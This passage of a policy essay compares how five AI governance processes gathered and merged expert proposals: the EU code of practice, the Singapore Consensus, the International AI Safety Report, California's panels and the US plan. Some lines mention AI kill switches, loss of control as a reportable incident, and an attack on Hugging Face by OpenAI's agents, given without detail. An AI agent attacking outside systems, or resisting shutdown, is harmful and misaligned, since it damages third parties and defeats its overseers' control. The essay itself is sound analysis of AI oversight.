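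This is a familiar kind of compromise, because it keeps a weaker version of the duty. The drafts show when the chairs changed their minds, but not which of the many comments persuaded them or whether the separate workshops made a difference. People who lost the argument therefore could not check the reasons for the decision.

The code makes each company that signs it responsible for the duties, and the law sets the dates. The duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. The code doesn't rank the duties, which makes sense because a company has to follow all of them at once. Most of the large Western developers signed, but Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

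### Two expert reports that left policy out

More than 100 people from 11 countries contributed to the Singapore Consensus of 2025, including researchers from China and the United States. The organisers wrote a first draft from the International AI Safety Report and other research agendas, then revised it after written comments and a meeting. The document covered three areas of technical research: assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after their release. It left out points that lacked broad support.

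*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), the second edition, followed in July 2026. It had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries and added resilience as a fourth area because growing misuse and malfunctions had shown that prevention alone wasn't enough. The contributors included employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Huawei and Alibaba, and one from the campaign group ControlAI. All took part as individuals, so the agreement doesn't bind their employers.

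Casper and Mindermann call the result "not a policy document", but it includes a note for policymakers that sorts the research into seven areas, such as cyberattacks, child safety and mental health. One of the note's priorities is shared reporting of serious cyber incidents that involve AI, which sounds much like a proposal from California or the Strategic Foresight Group. The difference is that Casper and Mindermann don't say who has to report, to whom or by when, so a record of this priority would leave those fields empty.

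The International AI Safety Report of February 2026 also involved over 100 experts. More than 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the United Nations nominated people to an advisory panel, but the writers kept control of the text. The report grew out of the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park, where governments commissioned a summary of the science. It describes difficulties that policymakers face, such as weak evidence about whether safeguards work, but it makes no policy recommendations and leaves the choice between policies to governments.

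Of the five, this report handles conflicts most simply, by describing them. If experts disagree about how likely loss of control is, the writers can set out both views and the evidence for each, whereas a legislature setting a reporting deadline has to pick a number.

Others still use the report as a source of proposals. Saeri and colleagues, for example, took mitigations from an earlier edition, so a safeguard it had only described could end up in a database of things to do.

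### Did a narrower question make agreement possible?

The two groups with the widest international membership both avoided saying what governments should do. They may have agreed because they had narrowed the question. Casper and Mindermann write that countries and companies share an interest in safety research, at least where it doesn't touch sensitive intellectual property, and that they give up little or no competitive advantage by agreeing on priorities. A duty to slow down would require them to give up much more.

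The EU code is a useful comparison, partly because Bengio chaired one of its working groups as well as the international report. Its question was also narrow, since the AI Act had already settled which duties companies have. But the participants argued until the end about what those duties meant, and one large company refused to sign. This suggests that agreement depends less on how narrow the subject is than on whether the text obliges anyone to do anything. The researchers in Singapore could broaden their subject to include resilience in 2026 and still agree, because the addition gave companies no new obligations.

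The choice of participants may also explain some of the agreement, since people who accept an invitation to a meeting on AI safety research probably already think such research is important. The two groups weren't independent either, because Bengio sat on the Singapore steering committee and Casper worked on both reports.

A research agenda may also leave out what would help most. On sexual images of children and AI tools that "undress" people in photographs, Casper and Mindermann say that the science is fairly mature and that the main obstacle is getting companies to standardise and adopt safeguards. They add that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents. A funder who followed the agenda could pay for excellent new methods while companies kept ignoring the existing ones. The experts did not need to agree on who must adopt the safeguards, so someone still has to decide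 that.

### California's experts and the legislature

California's process started from proposals its governor had once rejected. In 2024, Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required outside audits and a kill switch, a way to shut down a model in an emergency. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom creates panel on AI safety regulation, suggests possible ‘kill switch’* (2026), he worried that the bill would stifle innovation and that it exempted smaller models that could be dangerous.

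After the veto, Newsom set up a first group, led by three academics and policy experts. TIME's *California AI Policy Report Warns of ‘Irreversible Harms’* reports that the group asked more than 60 experts for comments and that one of its leaders, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, had prominently opposed the vetoed bill. EIN Presswire's *As Trump moves to decimate state AI laws*, which reproduces the governor's announcement, says that the group released a draft in March 2025 and a final report in June that took account of public feedback. Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety* (2025) says that the group's work became the basis for SB 53, the disclosure law that Newsom signed that September.

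The second attempt was much faster. On 18 September 2026, two months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Newsom ordered state agencies to bring experts together and deliver recommendations by 16 November. Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026) lists four changes that they had to consider:

- placing independent evaluators inside frontier companies;
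- having outsiders verify the safety documents that companies file with the state;
- creating a kill switch and testing regularly whether it works;
- counting loss of control as an incident that companies must report.

The order therefore largely determined the report's topics, as Trump's order had done for the American plan. But California's experts could add proposals that were not on this list, and they added the limit on using AI to design AI, the wider protection for whistleblowers and the surcharge on auditors' fees.

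The panel had only four members: the law and AI scholar Gillian Hadfield; Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office; the Stanford professor Rob Reich; and Jason Goldman, the first White House chief digital officer. None of them is listed with a current job at an AI company. Wiblin attributes the report to the state's Government Operations Agency, working with the emergency services office and the four experts.

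Neither the governor's announcement nor CalMatters mentions a public draft or a comment period. State senator Chris Cabaldon had planned hearings on AI for the autumn, however, and *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations* (Leathley, 2026) reports that lawmakers questioned AI executives and experts in October. These hearings were separate from the panel, and it's unclear how much its members took from them. Lawmakers were already discussing some of the same problems. In early October, Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reported assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's warning that evaluators have a conflict of interest when they sign contracts with the companies they evaluate.

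The experts avoided some conflicts by covering only catastrophic risk. They argued that auditors who learn to test for catastrophes will later find it easier to test for other harms, such as discrimination. They left other choices to the legislature, for example by asking the state only to "consider" assigning auditors. They were more specific about incident reports, proposing a separate 24-hour limit for imminent catastrophic risks, according to Al Bayan's Arabic news report *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*. They also admitted that it would be difficult to shut down a model already running on outside servers.

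It is obvious who should carry out most of the recommendations, because only the legislature can pass the law and only state agencies can license auditors. The timing is less clear. Mandatory testing needs auditors, but Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* says the law creating the auditor registry makes registration compulsory only from January 2029. Newsom's order brought some of the auditing laws' deadlines forward by about a year. A legislature that made testing compulsory in 2027 would have to bring deadlines forward even more or let companies use auditors the state hadn't yet approved.

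By the beginning of December 2026, the legislature hadn't passed any of the recommendations and wasn't due to return until 7 December. The governor had already gone further than the panel. On 23 November, Newsom said his administration had drafted a bill and wanted it passed within 30 days, before he left office (Saxena, *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*). That gave lawmakers about 16 days after their return to deal with shutdowns, audits, incident reports and limits on automated research.

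The legislative route also affects which recommendations become law. Wiblin explains that an ordinary law passed in 2027 would take effect in January 2028. An urgency measure takes effect as soon as the governor signs it, but it needs two-thirds of both houses. A law from a special session needs only a simple majority and takes effect about three months after the session ends. Democrats hold more than two-thirds of the seats, so they could pass an urgency measure, but a few reluctant members could demand weaker rules in return for their votes.

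The cap on automated research looks especially vulnerable, since the incoming governor left it out when he welcomed the report. If the report doesn't rank its recommendations, politicians will rank them when they decide which ones are worth a difficult vote.

### The five attempts side by side

| Process | Who was heard | How proposals were merged | What happened to conflicts | Priorities, owners and dates |
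|---|---|---|---|---|
| US AI Action Plan | 10,068 people and organisations | White House staff wrote the plan; they published no method | The administration's aims settled most; the plan avoided copyright | No ranking; agencies named for many actions; few dates |
| EU code of practice | About 1,000 participants, with extra workshops for developers | 13 chairs and vice-chairs wrote three drafts and a final text | The chairs decided, and the drafts show the changes | No ranking; companies that sign are the owners; dates come from the AI Act |
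| Singapore Consensus | Over 100 contributors from 11 countries, later 13 | The organisers revised a draft after comments | Points without broad support stayed out | Research areas without an order; no owners or dates |
| International AI Safety Report | Over 100 experts, and a panel with members nominated by governments | The writers summarised research | The writers described disagreements | None, because it makes no recommendations |
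| California | Four experts and two state agencies; the legislature held separate hearings | Not documented | The experts limited the subject and left some choices to lawmakers | No published ranking; state bodies would act; the governor asked for a law within 30 days |

The EU code comes closest to a plan, mainly because the AI Act had already set the goals, the dates and who had to act. The chairs had to work out only the content of the duties. A foundation or ministry without such a law would itself have to set the goals and dates and decide who must act.

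The official accounts leave out most of the steps between collecting proposals and producing a plan. No organiser published a list showing what happened to each proposal and why the unsuccessful ones were dropped. The accounts also don't describe a systematic check for recommendations that depend on or undermine each other, a method for ranking them, or a test of whether the chosen actions would be enough. Officials may well have done some of this privately, but outsiders can't tell which proposals they considered and rejected and which they never noticed.

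We can't tell from these cases whether the method caused each result. Only California allows even a rough comparison, because the same governor used a slow, open process in 2025 and a quick one with four experts in 2026. The first led to a disclosure law and the second to much stronger proposals. But the attack on Hugging Face and the public alarm of September 2026 came in between, and they might have led a panel with 60 experts and a public draft to make the same proposals.

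A direct test would be fairly inexpensive because the American comments are public. Two teams could receive the same sample of submissions and the same goals. One would write a plan in the usual way, while the other would keep records, check for conflicts and rank the proposals openly. Reviewers who didn't know which team wrote each plan could then count the lost proposals, the contradictions and the actions assigned to no one.
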